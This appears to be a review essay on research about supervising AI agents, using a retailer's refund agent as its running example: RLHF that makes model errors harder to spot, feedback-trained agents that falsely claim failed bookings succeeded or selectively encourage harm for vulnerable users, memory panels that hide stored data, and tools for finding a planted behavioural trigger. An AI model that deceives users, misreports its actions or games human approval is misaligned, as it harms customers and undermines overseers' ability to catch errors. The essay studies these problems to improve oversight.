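The GPT-4o account has no control group. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of whether training on approval makes a model's errors harder for people to notice. They compared models before and after training on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

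Thirty-five freelancers, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes for each. Ten computing or electronics students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were checking. The researchers trained the reading model separately on general preferences from a public website where people compare chatbots and on people's judgements of similar arguments.

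| | Reading, general preferences | Reading, task-specific judgements | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely rose. On the reading task, the freelancers who assessed the model trained on task-specific judgements were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

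The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes with both versions. On the programming task, students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence than the original, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer and argued more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that often passed every test the students thought of. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and had a mistake that evaluators could easily find.

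When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect feedback was the cause, since the training method was otherwise the same. For programming, though, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, rather than human approval itself, because the students relied on simple tests in a pilot study. The models were also small and from 2023, and people might have caught more errors without a time limit.

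The evaluators were competent readers and programmers, but they weren't managers checking work from their own departments. A support lead knows refunds better than a freelancer knows an unfamiliar passage, but she may have less than three minutes per case.

### Training on a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the feedback that a retailer is most likely to collect. Other language models played the users who gave the ratings. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected problems, and one of these situations closely resembles refunds.

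In that situation, a user asks the agent to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees only the conversation and tends to give a bad rating if the agent mentions the error. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

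In another situation, users sought help with problems such as substance abuse. When only 2% of them were inclined to reward harmful encouragement, the agent learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage only them, and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings and a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. When Williams and colleagues had one trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a reviewer couldn't rely on the stated reasons either.

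These experiments used only simulated users, who in some situations were implausibly easy to please. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce these effects. The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, because almost anyone would be pleased to hear that a booking went through and would have no way of seeing that it didn't.

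### Countermeasures

Two of the remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a buyer. They then used another language model to filter out conversations that looked harmful before training the agent. This helped in some situations and stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

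Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty is calculated to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. It doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there, and somebody has to recognise when a reply endorses something false. This may be feasible for refunds, because they can compare a claimed delivery date with the order record.

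*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that people's choices between two replies, however many are collected, can't show whether a reply is better or just more agreeable, and that prohibitions are therefore a sounder basis for training than preferences. The first claim seems too strong, because raters who check the facts can and do choose the less agreeable reply. Still, a prohibition suits the failed payment well. The rule "Never say that a refund has gone through unless the payment system confirms it" leaves little room for personal taste, and software can enforce it.

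The most direct remedy is to replace approval with the real outcome wherever it can be measured, as Wen and colleagues did with correct answers. A retailer can do a modest version of this. The support lead can ask her supplier whether customers' ratings are used for training and how long after the conversation they are collected. Each month, she can also check what the agent told customers in 50 highly rated conversations against the payment records. Checking only badly rated conversations would miss customers who were happy because the agent misled them.

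### When tired reviewers train the agent

So far the bias has come from what raters can't see or prefer to hear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add the reviewer's condition to the problem. They describe a possible loop:

1. An agent produces more plans and requests for approval than a person can examine properly.
2. The reviewer tires or loses touch with the work, and approves more quickly.
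3. The developer treats the approvals as evidence of success and trains the agent on them.
4. The agent produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim.
5. Reviewers examine these even less closely, and the next round of approvals is worse.

The danger in step 3 is hard to see, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed refund decisions are wrong. When the support lead is alert, she rejects 15 of the wrong ones and approves the other 85 decisions, including 5 wrong ones. When she is tired, she rejects only 5 wrong ones and approves 95 decisions, including 15 wrong ones. The share of errors among the approved examples rises from about 6% to 16%, but the approval rate also rises from 85% to 95%, which looks like progress on a dashboard.

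This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They cite other people's research for some of its links, but none for the loop as a whole.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers become less careful as approvals pile up | Accounts by people who supervise agents, and older research on automation |
| People favour fluent or agreeable output | Studies cited by Mitchell and colleagues, including one in which users preferred and trusted more sycophantic models |
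| Developers train on users' approval | OpenAI did so for the withdrawn update |
| Training on flawed approval makes errors harder to spot | Measured by Wen and colleagues with people short of time |
| The retrained agent makes its reviewers less careful still | No direct measurement |

The fourth row is the strongest, but Wen and colleagues limited their evaluators' time and didn't study fatigue. Nobody seems to have followed the same reviewers and the same agent through several rounds of approval and retraining.

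Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's preferences aren't a reliable guide to the quality of their oversight, because people often like output that makes them less sceptical. Reviewers may therefore fail to reject output that is too slick to check. Many agents don't train on their reviewers' approvals, so for them the third link is missing. But an agent that stores approved cases as examples to copy could enter a similar loop without any change to its weights.

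Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and checking the agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions. They also propose tracking whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers show more signs of fatigue. This last check is their own new idea and has not yet been tested. If a reviewer misses several planted errors, it would make sense to exclude that day's approvals from the training data.

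### How correcting a system changes the coach

Feedback can also distort the judgement of the person who gives it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) asked 153 crowdworkers to check 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. One group only marked each result as right or wrong. The other also corrected the boxes and was told that the system would learn from the corrections. The researchers had in fact prepared all the results in advance, with accuracy rising, falling or staying at 80% over three rounds.

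People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't, even when it was improving. The effects were small but statistically significant. The researchers suspected that people remember errors more when they have to fix them, because fixing an error takes more work than confirming a correct result.

This comparison changed both the work of correcting and the belief that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in the first of three new experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They added the two missing combinations, reused some of the 2020 data and kept accuracy at 80% throughout.

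The other two experiments used short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A system guessed the subject of each passage and listed the five words that had contributed most to its guess. One group gave no feedback that was supposed to change the system. Another corrected the guesses and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. The system was again presented as learning, but it did not learn, and its accuracy stayed at 80%.

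| Experiment | Participants | Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | Effect on trust | Estimates over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 crowdworkers | Lower | Lower | Real accuracy varied |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 crowdworkers | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant | Fell |
| Passages in a fixed order | 144 crowdworkers | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |
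| Passages in varied order | 94 computing students | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |

In the 2026 face experiment, people who corrected the boxes were more inclined than the others to think the system had got worse. Whether they believed it was learning made no significant difference. According to the 2026 paper's abstract, feedback also lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in this setting, but those results come from the 2020 study.

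Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the feedback was. Whether a box contains a face has a right answer, so correcting the box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. They note that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment, and that the text system also gave more explanation of its output.

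Another possible explanation is that effort spent on errors might matter more than objectivity. In the face experiments, people did extra work only on errors, whereas people giving feedback on passages could also improve the word lists of correctly classified ones. The group that corrected the subject of each passage also gave objective feedback, but it showed no loss of trust. These experiments can't settle which matters more.

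Earlier research was mixed. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its results even slightly. In another study they cite, people who could adjust a system for recommending citations found the same recommendations more relevant. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the 2020 result, because they concern preferences and willingness to use a system, and a person can underestimate a tool's accuracy and still want control over it. In some earlier studies the feedback also improved the system, so people may have liked the improvement more than the control.

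None of the participants in the four experiments were managers judging their own team's work. They had to give feedback on every item, and the sessions lasted well under an hour on average. For a support lead, the most useful result may be that people in the 2026 experiments thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, although the systems never changed. After a month of correcting wrongly refused refunds, she could easily think her agent is worse than it is, especially if her team mostly sends her the failures. Scoring the agent on the same set of past requests every month would be a better guide than her impression.

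People were also poor at telling whether the system used their corrections. In the 2026 face experiment, those who had been told that the system was learning rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" 4.71 out of 7 on average, although it had used none of their feedback.

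## Displays of what an agent has stored

Some products list an agent's stored entries in a *memory panel*, where a manager can check whether the agent has kept her corrections. But a bare list of sentences gives a support lead little to work with. To correct an entry, she needs to know where it came from, which cases it covers, when the agent last used it and what it changed. For an invented refund agent, part of such a panel might look like this:

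| Stored entry | Source | Scope | Last used | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund goods damaged in transit whatever the date | Support lead, 3 March, cracked kettle | All refund requests | Today, broken toaster on day 40 | Paid instead of refusing |
| Refuse refunds after 30 days | Written policy, 1 February | All refund requests | Today, broken blender on day 36 | Refused instead of paying |
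| Customers who attach photos need no further checks | The agent, 9 March; nobody approved it | All refund requests | Yesterday, six cases | Paid without asking a person |
| Offer free return postage | Support lead, 2 December | Christmas orders | 14 January | Nothing since |

The last two columns show that the first two entries conflict, though each looks fine on its own. The agent paid for the toaster but refused to pay for the blender. The source column shows that the third entry was the agent's guess, so the support lead can delete it without wondering whether a colleague had a reason for it. The fourth has had no effect since January, so she can probably delete it too.

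The "What it changed" column is the hardest to fill in accurately, because it compares what the agent did with what it would have done without the stored entry. Someone has to rerun the case with the entry removed to find out.

### What MemoSync displays

*MemoSync* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) is the most thorough study of such a display. It covers agents that write software, and its participants were developers and other people who had used AI coding tools, not managers.

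The researchers first interviewed 12 developers, half of them students, and went through a recent project with each. Eleven rarely looked at individual memory entries. One opened the agent's memory list during the session and found over a thousand lines. Seven had asked the agent what it remembered, but this gave them only the agent's own account. Eleven could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry.

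Zhang and colleagues sorted what the developers wanted to monitor into four stages. They then built a tool, also called MemoSync, that has a display and a way to intervene for each stage.

| Stage | What the user sees | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution: how memory changes | Proposed new entries, and old ones that look outdated, duplicated or contradictory | Accept, edit, merge or reject a change before it takes effect |
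| Selection: what the agent retrieves | The entries it plans to use for this request, and how | Add or remove entries before work starts |
| Execution: how the agent applies them | A citation in the reply when the agent acts on an entry | Stop the agent, correct it and let it continue |
| Impact: what effect they had | A verdict on each entry: violated, shaped the work, not applicable or no visible effect | See the evidence, and make the entry compulsory next time |

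Each entry also has one of three scopes: everything the person does, one project or one session. When someone wants to reuse an entry in another project, the tool strips out the details of the old project and rewrites the entry for the new one. It shows the original, stripped and rewritten versions so the user can see what changed at each step.

The agent writes the citations, so they are self-reports. For the final verdicts, the tool starts a separate branch of the conversation to check the whole exchange against the stored entries. This check can find violations that the agent never mentioned, which the display marks as "audit-found". But it runs on the same underlying agent, so it may share the agent's blind spots.

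Approving the agent's selection of entries for each task would suit a developer better than a support lead. A developer gives the agent a request and waits for the result, so reviewing a short list first is a small interruption. A refund agent answers customers while the support lead is doing something else, so she could realistically review changes to its memory and reports on their effects, but not approve the entries selected for every case.

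### The MemoSync experiment

For the experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 132 people online who had used at least one AI coding assistant. Each built parts of two websites, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, in four sessions that took about two hours altogether. Everyone worked with the same agent, but 44 people had each kind of memory:

- *Automatic memory*: the agent saved and changed entries by itself. People could read a summary and ask for changes, but could not edit entries directly.
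- *Shared file*: the person and the agent kept notes in the same text file, and the agent received the whole file with every request.
- *MemoSync*: the tool described above.

*Memory alignment* measured how closely the stored entries matched what the participant wanted stored, and *monitoring accuracy* measured how well the participant knew what the agent had stored. The researchers also compared how far participants thought the agent had applied an entry with a language model's judgment of how far it had, based on the finished code.

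The effect sizes in the table are rank-biserial correlations. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen MemoSync user has a higher value than a randomly chosen person from another group, minus the chance of the reverse. An effect size of 0.68 means the MemoSync user has the higher value about 84% of the time.

| Measure | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync | Effect size against automatic memory | Effect size against shared file |
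|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Memory alignment (content) | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Monitoring accuracy (content) | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Error in judging whether an entry was applied (5-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.52 | −0.56 |

All these differences were statistically significant. MemoSync users also supervised far more. They each checked the memory about 70 times, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups, and changed or approved something about 25 times, compared with less than once. Yet the researchers detected no difference in the perceived workload of monitoring or controlling memory (both effect sizes were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1). Further tests indicated that any difference was smaller than a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). There was no clear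 difference in working time either. These results are encouraging for busy managers, but participants were paid and took part for only two hours, so the study can't show whether the checks would become tedious over several weeks.

The results were weaker for scope. When an entry had to match the participant's wishes in both content and scope, MemoSync scored 69.0% and the shared file 50.0% (effect size 0.39), but MemoSync's lead over automatic memory was not significant (p = 0.101). Its lead over automatic memory in monitoring accuracy, 74.3% to 66.2%, was not significant either (p = 0.110). The two websites were so similar that carrying entries from one to the other rarely caused problems. A retailer whose agent handled both refunds and warranty claims would be a harder test, because a 30-day limit that is right for one could be wrong for the other.

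Uncritical ratings could also inflate the content scores. Participants rated stored entries from 1 to 5, and a 5 always earned full marks on both content measures, so someone who gave every entry a 5 would appear perfectly aligned and perfectly informed. The questionnaire included attention checks to catch people who rated without reading, but MemoSync users had approved many of the entries themselves and may have been more inclined to rate them highly.

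Task performance doesn't have this problem, since a language model scored the finished websites against a published list of requirements. The cause of the gain is less clear. MemoSync users were already ahead in the first session, before there was any earlier work to remember. Zhang and colleagues think the tool was saving and selecting useful entries from the first request onwards. Alternatively, the review steps may have made people think harder about what they wanted. The experiment tested all of MemoSync's features together, so it can't separate these explanations.

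The same agent had scored about 50% with no memory and nobody guiding it. Automatic memory and the shared file therefore helped little or not at all in these tasks, whereas MemoSync users scored about ten points higher. The researchers did not test this comparison statistically.

The shared file is perhaps the most instructive case for a manager, because its users knew least about what the agent had stored even though they could read and edit all of it. The file grew with each session, and people apparently lost track of its contents. A support lead could likewise lose track of a panel with 400 entries, so the panel should probably open with entries that are new, in conflict or recently used.

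In an exploratory analysis, better monitoring accuracy accounted for most of MemoSync's advantage in alignment, which also suggests that the main obstacle to alignment was not knowing what was stored. However, the estimate for the comparison with automatic memory was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 21.5 percentage points, and the same questionnaire measured both monitoring accuracy and alignment.

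### A week with nine developers

Zhang and colleagues also had nine developers, five of them students, use MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Three mostly inspected the memory before deciding whether to step in, five tended to edit entries directly, and one did both. One of the nine developers had previously kept a notes file of more than 2,000 lines, which was nearly impossible to review in full.

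Some of the displays helped developers catch errors. One developer stopped the agent immediately after seeing it cite the wrong entry. Another wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to a report that the agent had not followed a stored rule. Without the report, that developer would have missed the error.

Six of the nine participants let the agent work for longer stretches later in the week, and some said in interviews that they had become more willing to delegate. That could be justified trust or early complacency, and the deployment had no comparison group or measure of errors to distinguish the two. Several participants also wanted fewer confirmations. One thought the agent should save a stated naming preference to memory without asking. Saving without confirmation is reasonable for variable names but riskier for a rule that governs payments.

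### Reviewing updates, timelines and logs

Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) describe *AgentClick*, a simpler tool intended to make agents easier for non-experts to supervise. It adds a browser screen to agents that people normally control by typing commands. One panel lists the available memory files, which the user can load or unload with a click. The user can also review proposed updates before the agent saves them. When a session becomes too long for the model to read at once, the agent has to condense it into a summary, which the user can edit before the agent uses it.

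The tool also stores the reasons people give for their edits. In a demonstration, a user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in one email, and the agent used the same style in the next without being told. This saves repetition, but each entry needs to specify the situations it applies to, because emoji would probably be unwelcome in an email to a customer whose blender has just caught fire.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentClick with three such demonstrations but did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether non-experts notice a bad update when they review it.

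A *memory timeline* arranges what an agent has stored by date. Xu (2025), in *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents*, proposes one for people who build automated workflows without much programming. Users could pin an entry to keep it, strike it through to forget it, or merge its main facts into a more general store. A coloured marker would show which entries the system was likely to discard, based on this score:

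S = αR + βE + γU

R is how recent the entry is, E is how relevant it is to the current task, and U is the value the user has given it. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts toward the entry's score. The system deletes entries whose score falls below a threshold. Pinning an entry gives it a high U, and striking it through sets U to 0.

Taken literally, this rule can keep an entry that a user has struck through. Xu describes the strike-through as marking an entry for immediate deletion or merging, but the published procedure deletes only entries below the threshold. Suppose that all three weights and the threshold are 1, and the support lead strikes through a wrong entry the agent made an hour ago. R is close to 1, so if the entry's relevance to refund requests is 0.8, its score is still about 1.8 and the system keeps it. To prevent this, a "forget" button should override the score.

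Nobody has tested the timeline with users. Xu presents the interface as something he envisions, and the experiments simulated the person's feedback. The paper's chart of performance over time is an illustration rather than evidence, because it comes from a short script written to make the proposed system improve and a rival decline.

An *audit log* records what the agent did with its memory. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that logs which memory entries an agent consulted and whether it followed them. The log is append-only, so new events can be added but earlier ones can't be changed. Each memory entry also includes the task and session it came from, whether a person or the software created it, and how often it has been associated with success or failure. Agents can use the memory, but people curate it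 through separate tools.

Such a log could reveal the missed cases that some coaching tools leave out of their reports. If the agent consulted the damage rule for 27 of a month's 30 broken-goods claims, the log would show the support lead which three to read. She would still need a reliable way to identify all 30 claims, perhaps a checkbox on the refund form.

Jayaram and colleagues found that with the memory, an agent completed every task in 64.3% of scenarios, up from 50.0%. They did not test whether anyone could use the log to supervise the agent.

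The person and the agent can also work on the same documents. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a personal agent with a wiki that both can edit, where each immediately sees the other's changes. The wiki is easy to read, and the user owns the files. But the shared file in the MemoSync experiment suggests that people may stop reading such documents as they grow.

### Ordinary users and chatbot memory

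Studies of ordinary chatbot users mostly concern privacy, but they also show how little people notice about memory. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 30 of 40 users were unaware of the notice that appears when a chatbot adds to its memory, and 28 did not know it was using memory. All of them wanted to be able to edit, add or delete entries.

Users also don't ask for most entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of the ChatGPT memories it examined were stored without an explicit command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports 95% for 7,051 memory updates. If workplace agents behave similarly, a manager who remembers only what she told the agent to store will know about only a small part of its memory.

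Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tried to spare people the work of finding and deleting unwanted entries. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. They then built a filter called FENCE. The user chooses categories once, and FENCE keeps conversations containing that information out of memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the ordinary method of deleting entries afterwards. They said FENCE was more usable and trustworthy, and that they understood more clearly what the system would remember.

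The retailer could use such a rule to keep customers' health details out of its agent's memory. But FENCE excludes the whole conversation, so if a customer mentions an illness while explaining that her kettle arrived broken, the agent can't store anything useful from the case. The study also compared ways of protecting personal information, not ways of correcting a bad refund rule. There seems to be no research on ordinary users editing an agent's memory to improve its decisions.

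### When the panel is wrong

A memory panel can omit some of what an agent has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In June and July 2026, the researchers held about 3,800 conversations using two invented people with unusual personal details, so a system that later produced one of those details must have stored it. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less information than the systems had stored. After the researchers deleted everything they could, the systems revealed much less of the information, but all five still revealed some.

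Pasted text can also create entries. Jarin and colleagues found that when pasted text contained phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details than in ordinary conversations, and Claude 15% more. A customer who writes "Please remember that I'm entitled to 60 days" to a refund agent might create an entry by accident or on purpose, which is a good reason for the panel to show each entry's source. The study covered personal assistants, though, and a customer-service product may handle such messages differently.

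Deletion is difficult partly because memory systems make copies. The IBM system keeps short summaries for searching, stores the full originals elsewhere, and merges similar lessons into broader ones. If the support lead deletes the entry about customers who attach photos, a broader rule about "trustworthy customers" that drew on it might remain. Jayaram and colleagues describe tracing an entry's history through such mergers as an unsolved problem.

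Even a complete and accurate panel shows only what the agent has stored, and the agent may not act on it. In a worked example from *MemoSync*, an agent cites a rule to recalculate an order's total from the shop's own prices, but reports that it is reading the total from the customer's request. An entry can also look effective without changing anything, as may happen with an entry about damaged goods if the agent's written instructions already cover them.

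No panel displays what an agent has learned in its model's weights, so a manager can only examine how the agent's behaviour has changed.

### Making editable memory a legal requirement

Most memory panels exist because developers chose to offer them, and developers can remove or hide them. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that the law should require some interface features for agents, including memory that users can inspect and edit. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features suitable for regulation.

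The researchers argue that an agent may hold private details or wrong guesses about a person, who can't challenge them without seeing them. Usability already gives developers a reason to offer memory controls, but convenience, market pressure or the results of a product test could lead them to remove these. Several countries require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails, which is a precedent for requiring memory controls. The researchers also want rules to stop developers from hiding the controls deep in a settings menu.

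The case for acting on memory first is weaker. The same paper recommends starting with the features that developers have least reason to offer voluntarily, such as a display showing whether an agent's isolated work area is still secure. It also recommends testing new rules on users, in case the rules backfire.

A developer could easily satisfy a law that required only a panel without helping anyone. The panel could show four-fifths of what the agent had stored, and a copy of an entry deleted from the screen could continue to influence refunds. The law would also have to require that the panel be complete and that deletion work, and someone would have to test both. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators could check whether such features work as expected. The *FORGETMENOT* method of planting unusual facts and searching for them after deletion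 seems a practical place to start.

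## Displays of how an agent's behaviour has changed

A support lead who wants to know how a refund agent now handles a cracked kettle doesn't have time to read all its decisions. Displays of behaviour can choose decisions for her to review, find the ones she asks for, or count successes and failures. Most research on the first two kinds of display uses game characters and simulated vehicles, so it needs some adaptation for refunds.

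### Clips of important moments

A *policy summary* is a short selection of situations that shows how an agent generally behaves. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the situations by how much the agent's choice matters in each:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

I(s) is the importance of situation *s*. Q(s, a) is the value of action *a* in that situation, as in COACH, but here it is the agent's own estimate from training. Importance is therefore the difference in value between the best and worst available actions. If the agent values refunding a cracked kettle at 1, passing the case to a person at 0.4 and refusing at 0, the importance is 1. For an unused toaster returned a day late, the values might be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, so the importance is only 0.1 and the kettle case goes into the summary first.

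In the study, the software ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important moments, each as a 40-step clip. Important moments can resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also tried a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, in which a new moment can replace only the most similar one already in the summary.

One study tested whether people could tell how well an agent had learned. Three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty crowdworkers watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with the first five clips of play or with random clips. The advantage over random clips was modest and clear only for the comparison between 400 and 2,000 games. The first five clips misled people about the best agent, possibly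 because it took more risks early on. A support lead who judges an agent's update by its first few conversations on Monday morning could be misled in the same way.

In a second experiment with 48 crowdworkers, the more varied clips helped with the hardest comparison, between 200 and 400 games. In both experiments, people's confidence poorly predicted whether they had chosen correctly. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out.

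The main weakness is that what the viewer sees depends on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the agent has failed to learn that damage matters, and values a refund for the cracked kettle at 0.1, a handover at 0.1 and a refusal at 0.2. The importance falls to 0.1 and the kettle case drops out of the summary, although it is the one the support lead most needs to see. Clips of critical moments also don't show how often such moments occur. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews later methods that choose clips in other ways, for instance by contrasting the agent's action with an alternative.

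Most language-model agents don't produce a value for every possible action, so a refund agent would need another basis for ranking. The amount of money at stake would be easy to use and wouldn't depend on what the agent has learned.

### Where two versions disagree

Two summaries can look alike even when the agents behave quite differently, because both agents may handle the most important moments in the same way. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore show only the moments at which two agents would act differently. Their method, DISAGREEMENTS, works like this:

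1. One agent plays, and at every step the software checks what the other would do.
2. When the two choices differ, the software lets the second agent follow its own choice for a few steps, then returns it to the point where they split.
3. It scores each disagreement by how far apart the two agents end up, using both agents' estimates of the final situations.
4. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, and shows the viewer the highest-scoring disagreements with both agents on screen.

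Seventy-four crowdworkers compared three agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS. DISAGREEMENTS was less effective at conveying differences in style. When 45 crowdworkers judged which of two simulated drivers gave higher priority to a goal such as speed or distance, DISAGREEMENTS had a clear advantage in only one comparison, and Amitai and Amir attributed most of that advantage to an unlucky choice of HIGHLIGHTS clips. People's confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two displays in either experiment.

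This is probably the most useful of the game-based methods for someone managing a learning agent, since last month's version and this month's can serve as the two agents. The retailer would have to keep a copy of the old version, including its memory and instructions. Conversations are harder to replay than games because if the new version asks for a photo and the old one didn't, nobody knows how the customer would have answered. The support lead could still compare the two versions' first decisions on the same request.

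A written summary would be quicker to read than clips are to watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to summarise an agent's habits from descriptions of 50 recorded runs. Of 192 people recruited online, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when they had to match a summary to one of three agents, the text gave no significant advantage. For one agent, text made people more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

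The text can also contain errors. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos, and the average precision score was about 82%, with half marks for partial matches. One summary described an agent as frequently checking for walls, but none of the students who reviewed it had seen this. A support lead who reads "the agent now refunds damaged goods" should be able to click through to the refunds. Admoni and colleagues similarly propose attaching clips to each pattern in the text.

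### Asking to see particular behaviour

A manager often has a specific worry that a general summary may not address. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a tool that lets people search for clips of an agent's behaviour. The user picks a starting and an ending situation from drop-down menus, and can add something that must stay the same or change in between. In the paper's driving example, a user might ask for clips that start with the agent in lane 1 behind another car, end with it in lane 4, and keep it behind a car throughout. The software turns these choices into temporal logic and searches a library of recordings for matches.

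For refunds, the support lead could search for conversations that start with a report of damage after day 30 and end in a refusal. Somebody who knows the work has to choose the menus' conditions beforehand. The search also finds only what the agent has already done, so she would get no results for a kind of damage that no customer has reported yet.

Two studies tested the tool, with different participants and aims. In the first, 40 laypeople recruited online answered six multiple-choice questions by matching queries with videos or descriptions. They did better than chance on all six, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them. Most errors came from mixing up positions such as "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on what happened along the way. The study shows that people without training in logic can understand the queries, but it didn't test whether they could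 find anything wrong with an agent.

The second study did, but its 13 participants had all completed at least one university course in AI or machine learning. The researchers gave them agents with a hidden fault that changed the agent's behaviour after a particular event, such as driving in a certain position relative to another car. In one case, the agent started trying to hit other cars. Eight participants used ASQ-IT to search for the trigger, and the other five worked through 40 HIGHLIGHTS videos.

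All eight ASQ-IT users found the right trigger when they could choose from a list of four. When they had to give their own explanation, six revised their first idea after watching more clips, and four of those got closer to the correct explanation. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user revised an idea, and her score fell. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users rejected the correct explanation in favour of a vaguer one, partly because they couldn't call up the clips that would have shown which was right.

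So few people took part that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but the difference in how they worked is believable. A support lead who suspects that her agent refuses damaged goods whenever a customer mentions a gift can check this in minutes if she can search for such cases. It is unclear whether managers without any training in AI would form such suspicions, because the laypeople never tried to.

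### Showing teachers what the agent has inferred

Like the drivers in the InterPReT study, people who teach an agent by demonstration often don't know what it learned from their examples. *Explanatory trajectories* address this by showing what the agent would now do from various starting points.

In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 university staff and students taught a simulated robot to reach one of two goals from anywhere on a grid. Most were not novices, as 85% rated their experience in robotics at 4 or more out of 7. They gave five demonstrations per round, for up to ten rounds. One group watched five sample runs after each round, with successes and failures in about the same proportion as in the robot's behaviour overall. The other group saw sample runs only at the end. Both groups saw a score for the share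 of starting points from which the robot succeeded.

All the teachers who saw explanatory trajectories got their robot to 100%, and they needed fewer demonstrations than the teachers who didn't see them. In the other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of those six still fell short. To measure understanding, the researchers asked both groups to predict the robot's next move and its final destination, five times each.

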